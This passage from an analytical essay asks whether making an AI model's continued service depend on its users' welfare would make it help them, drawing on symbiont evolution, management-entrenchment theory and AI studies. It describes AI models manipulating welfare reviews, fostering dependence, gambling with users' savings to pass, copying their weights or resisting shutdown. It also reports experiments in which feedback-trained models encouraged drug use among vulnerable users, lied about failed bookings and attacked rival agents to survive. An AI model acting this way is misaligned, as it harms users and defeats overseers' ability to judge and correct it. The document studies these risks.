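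As with symbionts, tying an assistant's persistence to its users' welfare works only if the assistant loses more by failing them than it gains by every other route. Supporters and critics disagree about how often this condition holds and how much the assistant can persist by other routes before the tie stops working.

### How AI models stay in service

Ana's quarterly review is imaginary, and developers of real models decide which ones to keep on other grounds. Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, a list of the company's models and their retirement dates, says the company retires models "to ensure capacity for new model releases". Claude Opus 4.1 was retired on 5 August 2026, exactly a year after the date in its version name, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 lasted 14 months. The company counts the loss to users who value a particular model as a drawback of retirement, but its stated policy does not make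 a model's survival depend on those users' welfare.

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it released GPT-5, then brought it back. According to OpenAI (2026), some paying subscribers had asked for more time to move their work to a newer model, and preferred GPT-4o's warmth. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) notes that critics had faulted a version of the same model for being sycophantic. OpenAI retired it again in February 2026 because only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day. The attachment that brought the model back may have partly reflected real help, for instance with creative work, but it could have had the same effect without any such help.

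Even then, OpenAI removed GPT-4o only from ChatGPT and kept it available through its API, the interface that other companies use to build products on a model. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* describes the same arrangement for GPT-5.1 a month later. Some of the cloud platforms that sell Anthropic's models set their own retirement dates. Caswell (2026) found in *Where do old AI models go when they die?* that retiring a model almost never means deleting it. A model's manner can also persist in later models, since OpenAI used feedback from users who liked GPT-4o to shape the personality of its successors.

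A model's persistence, then, is only very weakly tied to any one user's welfare today. A company could strengthen that tie, and biologists have worked out how strong such a tie needs to be in some simple cases.

### How much transfer a partnership can tolerate

Lynch, Joshi and González-Casanova (2026), in *Coevolution of Codependent Hosts and Symbionts*, model hosts and symbionts that cannot live without each other. Each host carries many symbionts. One that takes more from its host multiplies faster than its neighbours, but the host then leaves fewer offspring. Selection among the symbionts in a host therefore favours taking, and selection among hosts favours giving. The symbionts evolve to help only if

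N > β(2Nm + K) / α

Here N is the number of hosts and K is the number of symbionts in each. The strength of selection between hosts, α, is how much a small step towards helping improves a host's success against other hosts. The strength of selection within a host, β, is how much the same step reduces a symbiont's success against others in the same host. The rate of transfer between hosts, m, is the chance that a host picks up one symbiont from elsewhere in a generation.

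Population size matters because a slightly better variant often dies out by chance in a small population, whereas a small advantage counts for more in a large one. The force of selection is therefore Nα for helping and β(2Nm + K) for taking.

Suppose α and β are equal and each host carries 1,000 symbionts. Without transfer, the symbionts become cooperative once there are more than 1,000 hosts (N > 1,000). At a transfer rate of m = 0.25, the condition becomes N > 0.5N + 1,000, so more than 2,000 hosts are needed. At m = 0.5 it becomes N > N + 1,000, which no number of hosts can satisfy, even though only half the hosts receive a newcomer in each generation and each newcomer joins 1,000 residents.

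Such a small inflow can have a large effect because the newcomers come from the whole population. A greedy strain that wins in one host can go on to win in others, instead of dying out with the host it has weakened. With a million hosts and m = 0.25, the symbionts evolve as if 501,000 of them were competing in each host instead of 1,000, so generous strains are much less likely to survive by chance.

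The exact thresholds don't carry over to software, but the limit on transfer is instructive. Cooperation requires the transfer rate m to be below α/2β, however many hosts there are. If selection is ten times as strong within hosts as between them, m has to stay below 0.05. If a company tested two versions of an assistant and gave everyone the one that kept test users talking longest, that version would reach every user in a single step, so having millions of users would be no protection. If the company instead chose the version that left test users best off, the same step would spread a version that helps users.

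Like transfer, room for more symbionts in a host can favour exploitation. Lynch and colleagues also let symbionts change how many of them a host could hold, for example by making its cells larger. A sixfold range in that number produced up to a twofold range in how exploitative the symbionts became. Similarly, an app that lengthened Ana's evenings online would make room for more apps to compete for that time. When hosts evolved ways to take more from their symbionts in return, the two kinds of exploitation often cancelled out, leaving the host no better off than before either had evolved.

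Lynch and colleagues conclude that symbionts come to benefit their hosts only under a narrow set of conditions. But their model assumes that any change that benefits a symbiont harms its host, and vice versa. That assumption fits a contest over Ana's time, money or private information, but not an assistant getting better at filling in tax forms, which could please both Ana and the company.

Two other assumptions limit the result. The model covers only partners that cannot live apart, so it applies to Ana after she has lost the ability to manage alone, not to how she lost it. It also assumes that hosts can't influence which of their symbionts win, whereas a pea plant can starve a nodule that doesn't supply nitrogen. The model is therefore strong evidence that dependence alone doesn't produce help, but weak evidence that dependence combined with sanctions wouldn't.

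### Several services and one user

Rivalry inside a host can also make symbionts harmful when none of them can reach a new host. Frank (1996), in *Models of Parasite Virulence*, warns that the route of transmission "does not inevitably influence virulence". In his simplest model of several strains sharing one host, a strain's success is

(its own greed ÷ average greed) × (1 − average greed)

The first part is the strain's share of what the host provides, and the second is how much remains to be shared.

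Two apps can take the place of the strains, with greed measuring how hard each presses for Ana's attention on a scale from 0 to 1. If both press at 0.2, each scores 0.8. If one raises its greed to 0.4, the average rises to 0.3, and the greedier app scores about 0.93 while the other drops to 0.47. The second app then gains by pressing harder too. Pressing at 0.5 each is the only combination where neither app can gain by changing its own greed. Each then scores 0.5, and both would have scored higher if both had left Ana alone more.

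Frank's general result is that greed settles at 1 − r, where r measures how closely related the strains in a host are. A single strain has an r of 1 and takes almost nothing. If n unrelated strains share the host, r is 1/n, so greed rises to 0.5 with two strains and 0.75 with four. Similarly, even if Ana's assistant were forbidden to serve anyone else, it could still gain by crowding out her other apps.

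There is an exception when a strain's success depends on the whole group rather than on how much it takes from the host. If every strain benefits equally from each sore on the host's skin, for example, no strain gains an edge over the others by causing more of them. A company could imitate this by paying all of Ana's services equally from one fund that grew as she did better. No service would then gain by taking time from another. But a service that spent money on helping her would share the reward with the others, so the services might stop competing for her time without doing much to help her.

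A service that exploits its user can also make the user easier for other services to exploit. A commentary from Peer Community In points out that parasites that suppress their host's immune response leave the host more open to other infections. Similarly, an app that had trained Ana to answer every notification would make it easier for other apps to interrupt her.

Some economists and computer scientists instead expect competition between AI providers to help the user. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) argues that a user can get the benefit of a well-aligned model from several badly aligned ones, provided that their biases differ enough. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) extend the argument to many users in *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*. In their setup, each provider first commits to how its model will converse, knowing that users will then choose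 among the models. If a drug maker's model favoured the company's own products, for example, a doctor could turn to a competitor's model.

Their main condition is that what a provider wants from Ana is separate from what it wants from other users, and that some mixture of the providers' aims for her comes close to her own. If each provider can also tailor its model to each user, every user does about as well as they would with a perfectly aligned model that has only the information all the providers share. Existing users keep that guarantee when a new user with unusual aims joins.

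A single model for everyone is less reliable. Collina and colleagues construct a case in which providers reveal nothing useful to anybody, because information that would help some users would lead others to act in ways the provider dislikes. Adding a user can then break a guarantee that earlier users had. This makes precise the worry that an assistant will gain new users by failing old ones, and it suggests that Ana is safer if the company can tailor the assistant to her.

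The two lines of theory disagree because they assume different ways of winning. Frank's parasites win by taking more from a host that has no say. Collina and colleagues assume that users try the models, learn how much each one helps and choose the best. If Ana chose by how much she enjoyed the conversation, their guarantee would no longer hold. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, found that training language models to win over simulated audiences usually made them both more popular and more deceptive or otherwise harmful.

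### When hosts fight back

A host that can defend itself might be expected to fare better, but defence can sometimes make a symbiont harsher. In the model of Shillcock, Úbeda and Wild (2023), in *Vertical transmission does not always lead to benign pathogen–host associations*, hosts evolve along with a pathogen that can spread both to their offspring and to unrelated hosts. The pathogen does best when the rate at which it kills its hosts is

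harm = n/(1 − n) × (μ + γ − vb)

μ is the rate at which hosts die of other causes, γ is the rate at which infected hosts recover, and b is the rate at which they give birth. v is the chance that a newborn inherits the infection. The number n, which has a different meaning here from the one in Frank's model, is the return on harm: doing 1 per cent more harm makes the pathogen n per cent better at infecting unrelated hosts.

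The bracket shows how much the pathogen loses when its host dies. If the infection will soon end anyway, through recovery or death from another cause, the loss is small and selection favors exploiting the host quickly. Infected births have the opposite effect, because a dead host has no more young. The following figures are illustrative and use n = 0.5, μ = 0.1 and b = 0.3. The last column is the chance that an infected host dies of the infection before it recovers or dies of something else.

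| Inheritance | Recovery rate (γ) | Harm | Chance of dying of the infection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (v = 0) | 0.5 | 0.6 | 50% |
| Full (v = 1) | 0.5 | 0.3 | 33% |
| Full (v = 1) | 0.9 | 0.7 | 41% |

Full inheritance halves the harm the pathogen does if the host doesn't change. But because the infection now also reaches the host's young, hosts gain more by clearing it quickly. If they evolve a recovery rate of 0.9, the pathogen does best by causing more harm than it did with no inheritance. These figures keep b fixed, but in the full model faster recovery leads to fewer host births, which would raise the harm further.

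An infected host in the last row is still less likely to die of the infection than one in the first, because it recovers sooner. Shillcock and colleagues likewise found that in the full model, inheritance almost never made death more likely than it was without inheritance. But the host's total loss, which includes the poorer prospects of its young, was sometimes greater with inheritance than without it.

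Benign outcomes return when harming the host does little to infect others, or when the host population grows quickly, which makes inheritance a better way for the pathogen to spread. They also return when recovery demands so much of the host that it tolerates the infection instead, though for some settings of the model a demanding recovery has the opposite effect. The starting point can matter too, since a mild pathogen and a weakly defended host may grow steadily milder while a harsher pair escalates.

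Biologists dispute how general the escalation is. Ghodsi and Wild (2025), in *Virulence and Vertically Transmitted Pathogens*, found it again in a model where crowding limits the number of hosts. They contrast this with a model by Brotman and Wild in which more inheritance of the symbiont always reduced harm. Defences burden every host in Brotman and Wild's model, but only infected hosts in their own model and the earlier one. The effect of shared fate can therefore depend on a detail of the host's biology that has nothing to do with the symbiont.

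In Ana's case, the closest equivalent to recovery is leaving. Suppose a trick would earn the company $200 at once and then drive her away. If she would otherwise have stayed for ten years at $20 a month, the company would lose $2,400. If customers have learned to change assistants every six months, it would lose only $120, so the trick would be profitable. An assistant therefore has little reason to protect its users' future if they never stay long.

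Letting users switch still helps when they switch because of how the assistant behaves. If Ana left only assistants that treated her badly, a good one could expect ten years with her. Hosts in the model, however, clear mild and harsh strains at the same rate, so a mild strain gains nothing by its mildness when recovery speeds up. Switching may likewise do harm when users are simply restless.

The condition about costly recovery doesn't carry over so well, because a pathogen loses what it lives on when its host dies, while a company can keep collecting a subscription from a miserable customer. Ana therefore wouldn't necessarily be safer if she found it hard to leave, as the condition might suggest. The more useful counterpart is to the condition about growing host populations. It would be an assistant that earned more from Ana as she prospered, perhaps through a fee that rose with her savings,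 though that fee would reward wealth and not the rest of her welfare.

### Closing the other routes

Hosts sometimes evolve to block one of the routes by which a symbiont spreads. *Maternal transmission as a microbial symbiont sieve* models one such case. If a father carries a harmful symbiont and the mother doesn't, a gene that stops him passing it on gives their young an advantage. In the model, this advantage can lead hosts to evolve transmission through one parent only. Ana can't alter how an assistant spreads, but a company or regulator could.

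| Route to persistence | What might close it | What that would cost |
|---|---|---|
| New users replace those it fails | Limit new sign-ups until existing users have done well for a set time | Slower growth, and a wait for people it could help |
| Total revenue hides individual losses | Review and renew the service separately for each user | A reliable review of every user |
| Other products and platforms carry on using it | Make a withdrawal apply everywhere | Businesses lose a model that may serve them well |
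| Attached users campaign for it | Give the decision to someone independent | Overruling what users say they want |
| Its successors inherit its manner | Test each successor for the same harm | Slower releases, and some lost improvements |
| It crowds out other services | Pay services for the user's overall welfare | Weaker rewards for the one that helps most |
| The developer stores its weights | Delete them if it fails | Lost research, and a stronger motive to resist shutdown |

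An AI system able to copy its own weights to an outside computer would have a further route, which only good security could close.

Closing every route that bypasses the user's welfare might also put the provider out of business. If a tenth of customers left every year for reasons unrelated to the assistant, such as moving abroad or dying, a customer base with no new customers would lose about seven-tenths of its members in 11 years. Symbionts have the same difficulty. Lipsitch, Siller and Nowak (1996), in *The Evolution of Virulence in Pathogens with Vertical and Horizontal Transmission*, note that parasites generally need some horizontal transmission to survive. Most plant viruses that travel in seeds can also spread in other ways, according to García-Ordóñez and Pagán (2024), in *Vertical and horizontal transmission of plant viruses*.

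Giving each of a million users a separate model whose renewal depended only on that user would lead to far higher computing costs than sharing one model. A company could save money by sharing the weights and renewing only the personas separately for each user, but that would put little selection pressure on the weights, which produce most of the assistant's behaviour.

Partly closing a route can still work if it leaves the neglectful assistant with fewer users than the considerate one. The neglectful assistant lost 200 users and gained 300. If a rule limited it to 150 new users, it would end with 950, fewer than the considerate version's 1,000. A limit of 250 would slow its growth but still leave it ahead. García-Ordóñez and Pagán describe a model by Yamamura with a similar threshold, in which the interests of host and parasite diverge until inheritance becomes important enough, and then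 align. In the virus experiments, by contrast, more time without infectious spread went with less harm, which suggests that smaller steps can help too. A regulator who didn't know which pattern applied would have to measure what neglect gains an assistant and set the limit below that.

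## Whether welfare can be measured so that only helping raises it

Suppose the company ensures that Ana's assistant can continue only by passing its quarterly review. Anything that raises the reviewer's score then helps the assistant persist. Supporters of shared fate need a score that only helping Ana can raise. Critics doubt that anyone can devise one, because Ana could also score well if she had come to depend on the assistant or misjudged how she was doing.

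### Renewing an assistant that the user would miss

One natural rule renews the assistant if Ana would be worse off without it. Say her life scored 60 out of 100 before she had an assistant, and compare three that the company might have given her:

| Assistant | Score with it | Score after losing it | Loss on removal | Gain since before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does her paperwork well | 70 | 60 | 10 | 10 |
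| Builds dependence | 62 | 45 | 17 | 2 |
| Teaches her to cope | 70 | 68 | 2 | 10 |

The rule counts only how much Ana loses when an assistant is removed, so it ranks the assistant that builds dependence first, even though she is 8 points worse off with it than with either of the others. The assistant that teaches her ranks last because she has learned to manage without it.

Economists have studied the same problem in company managers. *Management Entrenchment* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1989) models a manager whose pay depends on how much more the firm would earn under him than under the best replacement. Suppose it would earn 100 under him and 80 under the replacement. He spends 15 of the firm's money on a project that raises earnings by a tenth under either manager. The firm now earns 110 under him and would earn 88 under the replacement, so the difference has grown from 20 to 22, although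 the project has left the firm 5 worse off. The board can't recover the 15 by replacing him, so the cost doesn't count against him when the board compares the two managers.

The same reasoning covers a secretary who keeps files nobody else can follow, and managers who make staff and suppliers promises that depend on the managers' personal reputation. Shleifer and Vishny mention the director Steven Spielberg, who threatened to stop making films with the Warner studios if his friend Steve Ross left as chief executive. An AI assistant could gain a similar hold if Ana's bank, doctor and sister all got used to dealing with it instead of her.

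In the basic model, only the manager's own shares in the firm give him a reason to avoid the wasteful project. If his pay is half the gap, he gains from the project when he owns a tenth of the firm but loses when he owns three-tenths. Internal coupling would give an assistant a similar reason for restraint, because the assistant would bear part of any harm it did to Ana. The evidence for the theory is indirect, and Shleifer and Vishny concede that it is hard to rule out the simpler explanation that managers just like the projects they choose.

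*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence that AI help can lower what people manage alone. The researchers gave people 15 fraction problems. Some people had an AI model's help with the first 12, then lost it without warning. They solved 57 per cent of the last three problems, compared with 74 per cent for people who never had the AI. The screening may have exaggerated this difference, because weak participants could pass it with the AI's help. When the researchers screened people on unassisted problems instead, the figures were 71 and 77 per cent.

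The loss was concentrated among those who said they had mostly asked for answers. They solved 65 per cent, while those who had asked for hints solved 76 per cent, about the same as people without AI. Participants chose how to use the AI, so this comparison can't show that asking for answers caused the loss.

*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) summarises a larger trial by Bastani and colleagues, with roughly 1,000 high-school students. Access to GPT-4 raised students' scores in mathematics practice by 48 per cent, but in a later exam without it they scored 17 per cent lower than other students. If both figures applied to a single test on which other students scored 100, taking the AI away would lower its users' scores by 65 points, from 148 to 83. Under the rule, the AI would get credit for all 65 points, including the 17 by which it had lowered their unaided scores.

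This kind of dependence isn't inevitable. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) found no sign that earlier AI use harmed people's performance on a follow-up exercise without AI. Among people with less education, those who had used the AI earlier did modestly better than those who had never had it.

### Measuring from before adoption

Comparing Ana's score with the 60 she had before she adopted an assistant reverses the ranking. The assistant that does her paperwork gets credit for 10 points, and the one that builds dependence gets credit for 2. An assistant can't change her earlier score, so it can't improve its result by making her less able to cope.

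But the comparison with her earlier score of 60 becomes outdated as her life changes. If an illness would have reduced her score to 50 without help, an assistant that keeps it at 60 appears to have done nothing. If a better job would have raised her score to 75, an assistant that holds it at 70 appears to have added 10 points, even though she would have scored 5 points higher without it. After five years, her job, her health and perhaps her family are different from when she scored 60.

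The company could estimate how Ana would be doing without her assistant by looking at similar people who never had one. Ideally it would choose at random who got an assistant, so that the groups didn't differ from the start. The comparison becomes harder as fewer people live without AI. An assistant could also make Ana look better off by harming the people in the comparison group, for instance by answering their letters last.

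### Renewing on reported wellbeing

The reviewer could instead ask Ana how she is doing and renew the assistant if she says she is well. Say an assistant that spends the quarter helping her has a 0.7 chance of renewal, since bad luck can spoil her answer. One that works on the answer itself, perhaps by cheering her up on the morning of the review, has a 0.9 chance unless the company detects it and refuses renewal. If the company detects a share d of such cases, influencing her pays as long as

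0.9 × (1 − d) > 0.7

which holds until detection reaches about 22 per cent. An audit that caught one case in five would still leave influence slightly ahead, at 0.72.

The detection rate the company needs depends on the penalty. If detection brought only a warning that left the assistant a 0.5 chance of renewal, the company would have to catch half of all cases. The rate also depends on how reliably the review rewards help. If a fairer review raised the honest assistant's chance to 0.8, catching 11 per cent would be enough. A review that allowed for bad luck could therefore discourage influence as much as doubling the number of audits.

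An assistant could also influence the answer without meaning to, if its manner pleased Ana without doing her much good. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) show how much the result depends on what a reviewer asks and when. About 2,000 adults in the UK talked with a language model every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity so that it sought a personal relationship with some people and avoided one with others.

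In the first session, participants found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the difference had shrunk to 4 points. These versions also improved people's mood slightly more after each conversation. But at the end of the month, the researchers found no difference in emotional or social health between the two groups, even though the relationship-seeking group had felt about 6 points sadder, out of 100, when conversations ended.

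The relationship-seeking versions would have looked better if judged by how people felt straight after a conversation or how sorry they were when it ended, but no better if judged by people's health at the end of the month or how helpful they found the model.

### What the review leaves out

Even an honest answer from Ana covers only part of her life. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, study workers with several duties, only some of which their employer can measure. One of their examples is the dispute over paying teachers by test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would neglect curiosity and creative thinking to drill whatever the tests covered. Some might even cheat, like the South Carolina teacher who in 1989 gave her geography classes the answers to a state test to improve her own rating.

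Holmstrom and Milgrom's main result concerns a building contractor. The homeowner can measure whether he finishes on time but not how much care he takes. Suppose he is willing to work ten hours without a bonus and doesn't mind how he divides them, and the value of the job is the hours he spends on care multiplied by the hours he spends on speed. On a flat fee, he will follow an instruction to spend five on each, which makes the job worth 25. If the homeowner offers a bonus for speed, he spends all his time on speed. Even if the bonus persuades him to work 12 hours, the job is worth 0 × 12 = 0. They prove that a flat fee is best whenever the job is worthless without the part that nobody can measure.

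Ana's review could record her sleep, savings and mood, but could hardly record whether the assistant tells her unwelcome truths or leaves her room to make up her own mind. If what the review misses matters enough, it is best not to tie the assistant's persistence to her measured welfare at all.

This is a serious objection to shared fate, but it depends on the contractor being willing to do careful work without a bonus. An assistant that didn't care about Ana would do nothing for her if it received the equivalent of a flat fee.

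Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest putting easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another. The company could renew one system according to how well it managed Ana's bills, and have a separate system, with no renewal at stake, talk with her in the evenings. That would remove the incentive to steer her conversations towards a good score, though the second system would still need another reason to treat her well. When an employer can't measure good work, it can partly replace rewards with bans on some activities. For example, the company could bar the assistant from discussing the review with her.

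### Pass marks

The review also reduces Ana's score to pass or fail, so the assistant has little reason to help her further once she is safely above the pass mark. When she is just below it, the rule rewards reckless advice. Suppose the pass mark is 65 and Ana is at 62 with a month to go. Careful help would bring her to 64, still a fail. If the assistant persuades her to put her savings into a friend's restaurant, there is a 30 per cent chance that she rises to 68 and a 70 per cent chance that she drops to 45. On average she ends up at about 52, 12 points worse than with careful help, but the assistant's chance of renewal rises from zero to 30 per cent.

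Shleifer and Vishny expect managers to gamble in the same way. A manager who is almost certain to lose his job may keep it if he buys another business that suits his skills better and the venture succeeds. He is spending the shareholders' money, so he will overpay for that chance. Shleifer and Vishny cite a study in which firms with low stock market valuations lost further value when they announced a bid for another company. This fits the theory, though bad judgement would produce the same pattern.

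A graded tie removes this reason to gamble. At one day of further service per point, careful help would earn the assistant 64 days, while the restaurant would earn it about 52 on average. Holmstrom and Milgrom describe a related advantage of pay that rises in a straight line with results. In their model, such pay leads the agent to work equally hard throughout the period, whatever the results so far.

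But if a higher welfare score gives the assistant a longer term, a false gain in the score extends the term as much as a real one. Longer terms also delay the company's next chance to stop an assistant that has started to do harm.

### The user who would do better alone

Some users might do best with no assistant. Suppose Ana's life would score 60 without one and 57 with even the best one, because its help replaces the small favours that kept her friendships going. The right advice is to cancel the service, but under any of these renewal rules, an assistant that gave that advice would be ending its own service.

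If the assistant keeps quiet and the review is accurate, it won't be renewed either. It can continue only if it misleads the reviewer or makes Ana less able to cope alone. Such an assistant therefore has more to gain by undermining the review when the review is more accurate.

*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to think that such users exist. The researchers asked 625 regular ChatGPT users in the United States to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Most had used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks. Loneliness fell by a tenth of a standard deviation more in the two-week group. That group also met more people in person, and its working hours did not measurably change. Some participants said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues for help they would otherwise have sought from AI.

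This doesn't show that most participants were better off without AI. The effect was small, and the two-week group's mood and broader wellbeing didn't measurably improve. The study recorded how long people worked but not how much they achieved. All the participants had agreed to give up AI for $40 a week, so the sample probably left out those who valued it most. But the average change can be small even when stopping makes a large difference to a few people.

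To recognise these users, a reviewer has to compare the assistant with having no assistant, as well as with its rivals. *The Confidence Game* (2026) does this in a model of users who rely on an AI agent's reports. It expresses a user's loss as a percentage of what an honest agent would have added, so a loss of more than 100 per cent means the user would have been better off without the agent. For example, if an honest agent would raise Ana from 60 to 70, a loss of 150 per cent would leave her at 55. Users who took the reports at face value lost 36 per cent when every agent was able, and 562 per cent when none was.

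The company could also reduce what the assistant loses when its user leaves. Shleifer and Vishny suggest that generous severance pay or some job security would give managers less reason to make themselves irreplaceable. Similarly, the company could give an assistant a new user when its current one leaves. But if the new user were guaranteed, and the assistant had only a 0.7 chance of renewal if its current user stayed, it would have a reason to drive away people it was helping. To prevent this, the company would have to give the assistant a new user only if Ana did better after she left, and someone would have to measure that.

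### Measuring from outside

A reviewer could rely less on Ana's own account and more on evidence that is harder for the assistant to influence, such as medical checks or controlled trials. Trials can detect real benefits. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a trial at several institutions that compared people with and without a wellbeing app after two, four and six weeks. Resilience rose in the group with the app and stayed steady in the other.

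*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises another trial, which assigned 183 people to chat with an AI companion or play word games every day for three weeks. Overall, the companion made no difference to loneliness or relationships, and the word games were more habit-forming. Results differ between products, so a company can't rely on a trial of another company's product.

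All these trials compare averages across many people. Zhao and colleagues needed hundreds of participants to detect a change of a tenth of a standard deviation, which would be too small to distinguish from the ordinary ups and downs of one person's life. Ana's review has to be based on a single user's welfare, because renewing the service on its average results would let the company offset harm to some users with benefits to others.

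An average can also miss serious harm to a few people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an OpenAI estimate that about 0.15 per cent of users active in a given week show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. If each of them lost 40 points and nobody else changed, the average would fall by only 0.06 points, even though 1,500 people in a service with a million users would have suffered that loss. The report also describes the evidence on AI and mental health as limited, with small samples and few long-term studies.

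A company could use trials to find small effects across all users of a version, and individual reviews to find large harms. Moderate harm to individual users would still be hard to detect.

A welfare measure could also assess the assistant's conversations instead of its users' lives. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) tests models' social behaviour on questions from real users. It can find bad replies before they do much harm, but not the attachment or dependence that builds up over months of use.

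### Waiting for the results

In *Position*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue that companies should offer a mode that aims at users' long-term wellbeing. They propose asking users days or weeks later whether they regretted a decision or had made progress towards a goal. Suppose Ana keeps asking whether a man who rarely replies is interested in her. "He's probably just busy" is a harmless answer once, but if she hears it for two months, she may put off facing the truth. A rating after each conversation would miss this.

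Delayed results are harder to learn from. If Ana has ten conversations a day with her assistant, a single quarterly score covers about 900 of them and doesn't show which ones helped. Anderson and colleagues suggest training another model to predict the eventual result from part of a conversation, or scoring replies for habits that psychologists associate with wellbeing. Either would give quicker feedback, but the assistant would again be working towards a proxy, and someone would have to keep checking that the proxy still predicted how people fared.

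Delay also gives users time to drop out. Suppose 80 of an assistant's 100 users score 70 and the other 20, whom it has harmed, score 40. The average is 64, just below the pass mark. If 10 of the harmed users don't answer the follow-up, the average rises to nearly 67 and the assistant passes. Anderson and colleagues want follow-ups to be voluntary and to collect as little as possible, which protects privacy but makes missing answers more likely.

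Some results would also arrive too late. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 4.1 after a year, so a review of its users' lives five years later could no longer affect whether the service continued, though the review could still guide the company's choice of later models.

### Trial periods without the assistant

Pausing the service is a direct way to find out how Ana copes without it, but the result depends on how long the pause lasts. *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), a study of young adults with AI partners, describes people who tried to stop, felt lonely and went back. If Ana's score drops from 62 to 45 in the first week but recovers to 60 after three months, a one-week trial will measure a loss of 17 points and a three-month trial only 2.

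A short trial can also miss a benefit of stopping. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, people who gave up AI for two weeks reported feeling more competent and independent than the others only in a follow-up survey two weeks after the experiment. Fewer people answered that survey, so this finding is less certain than the fall in loneliness.

Some losses may be permanent. If Ana has lost her friends or forgotten how to manage money, a longer pause won't necessarily return her score to 60. The reviewer would then need her score from before she started using the system to tell whether the drop reflected help or dependence.

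An assistant that knew the date of the pause could leave Ana's bills in a mess. The company could choose the date at random and require the assistant to keep records that any other service could read. It could also limit how much of her life the assistant took over each quarter. Shleifer and Vishny describe a similar limit, in which a head office rations the money its divisions can invest so that it can judge a manager's results before trusting him with more. Such limits block some good projects as well as bad ones, and Ana might wait a year for help she needed now. A pause could also be dangerous for someone whose assistant reminded her to take medicine.

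### Rewarding independence

The company could reward the assistant for how well Ana manages during the pause, compared with how she managed before she had it. The assistant that does her paperwork would then score 0, the one that builds dependence −15 and the one that teaches her 8. *Positive Alignment* (2026) makes a related proposal to track people's autonomy, skills and resilience as well as their mood.

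This needs a sound measure of independence, and the obvious ones are poor. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) found that how young adults described their dependence on AI did not match some existing measures, particularly those based on time spent. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, the hours people usually spent with AI didn't predict how much their loneliness fell when they stopped using it, though it fell more for people who had held their accounts for longer. A reward for keeping Ana's hours down could therefore penalise useful work without making her less dependent.

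Independence is also only part of what a user wants. She may be happy never to do her own tax return again, and an assistant that insisted on teaching her would waste her time. For someone who can't read small print, relying on a system that reads it aloud isn't a failure. If welfare were measured only by independence, an assistant would have no reason to offer help that left the user's abilities unchanged.

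Anderson and colleagues would let users choose between an assistant that does a task for them, one that works through it with them and one that challenges them. Ana could ask for coaching with money and leave the tax return to the assistant. The review would then test her independence only where she wanted it. But the review would be easier to pass if she asked for no coaching, so the assistant would have a reason to persuade her that she had nothing left to learn.

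## What AI systems do when their success depends on users' responses

An assistant that could gain by misleading Ana might still never do it. Supporters and critics of shared fate disagree about how readily AI systems would mislead users for gain. There is now some evidence, but it concerns systems that developers rewarded or kept for users' approval, continued use or attachment, which are only proxies for welfare.

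No published experiment appears to have made a language-model agent's survival depend on a person's welfare. The closest experiments threaten the agent's survival in other ways. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), agents in a simulated world need energy to stay alive. When two agents ran short of energy, GPT-4o attacked the other agent in 83 per cent of trials, but in only 17 per cent when the prompt called the situation a game. Claude 3.5 Haiku never attacked, and shared its energy in 83 per cent of trials. These percentages are all multiples of a sixth, so each condition may have had as few as six trials. *MemeEconomy* (2026) had ten models choose memes for an audience. On average, they chose a harmful meme about 15 percentage points more often when under economic pressure to survive.

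A threat to survival can therefore change what some models do. But these agents needed energy or income to survive, so harming someone didn't endanger the agent that did it. In Ana's case, harming someone would endanger the agent, at least if the review was accurate.

### Training on approval

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes an early test of what a model learns from its users' ratings. The researchers started with a small Llama model that had already been through safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. The researchers trained the model towards replies with high ratings and away from those with low ones, and repeated this until the ratings stopped rising.

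One study used four kinds of conversation in which a bad reply could earn a good rating. Some users told a therapy chatbot about a temptation, such as taking drugs, and wanted encouragement to give in. Others asked whether to try something harmful, or raised political questions. The rest wanted to book a ticket, but the chatbot's booking tool failed and they couldn't see the failure.

Within a few rounds, the model learned to encourage drug use, leave out the dangers of risky choices and agree with extreme political views. When a booking failed, the model often claimed it had succeeded or tried to talk the user out of the trip. The researchers designed these users to reward harm, so the result doesn't show how often real people would teach a model to behave this way.

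In the next experiment, only 2 per cent of the therapy users were easy to influence, while the others gave high ratings to sound advice. The model learned to recognise the vulnerable users from hints about their character. It encouraged those users to give in to their temptations and kept giving everyone else appropriate advice.

Ratings can favour a chatbot that encourages only the users who prefer encouragement to honest advice. Suppose a service has 10,000 users, and 200 of them give honest advice 2 stars and encouragement 5. The other 9,800 give honest advice 5 stars and encouragement 1. If the chatbot advises everyone honestly, its average rating is 4.94. If it encourages everyone, the average is 1.08. It can average 5 only by encouraging the 200 and advising the rest honestly. A developer watching the average would see a slight improvement, from 4.94 to 5, when the chatbot switched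 from advising everyone honestly to this mix.

Williams and colleagues found this hard to prevent. Mixing in ordinary safety training data, up to three-quarters of the total, barely reduced the harm in the therapy conversations. It improved the model's scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language, so the model looked safer than it was. They also used a separate model to discard harmful conversations before training. That often helped, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped lying about the ticket and learned to steer users away from booking instead, which is harder to detect.

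The researchers also let a trained model reason privately before it replied. There, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. A reviewer who reads an assistant's reasoning might therefore feel reassured when they should be worried, though such reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reached its answer.

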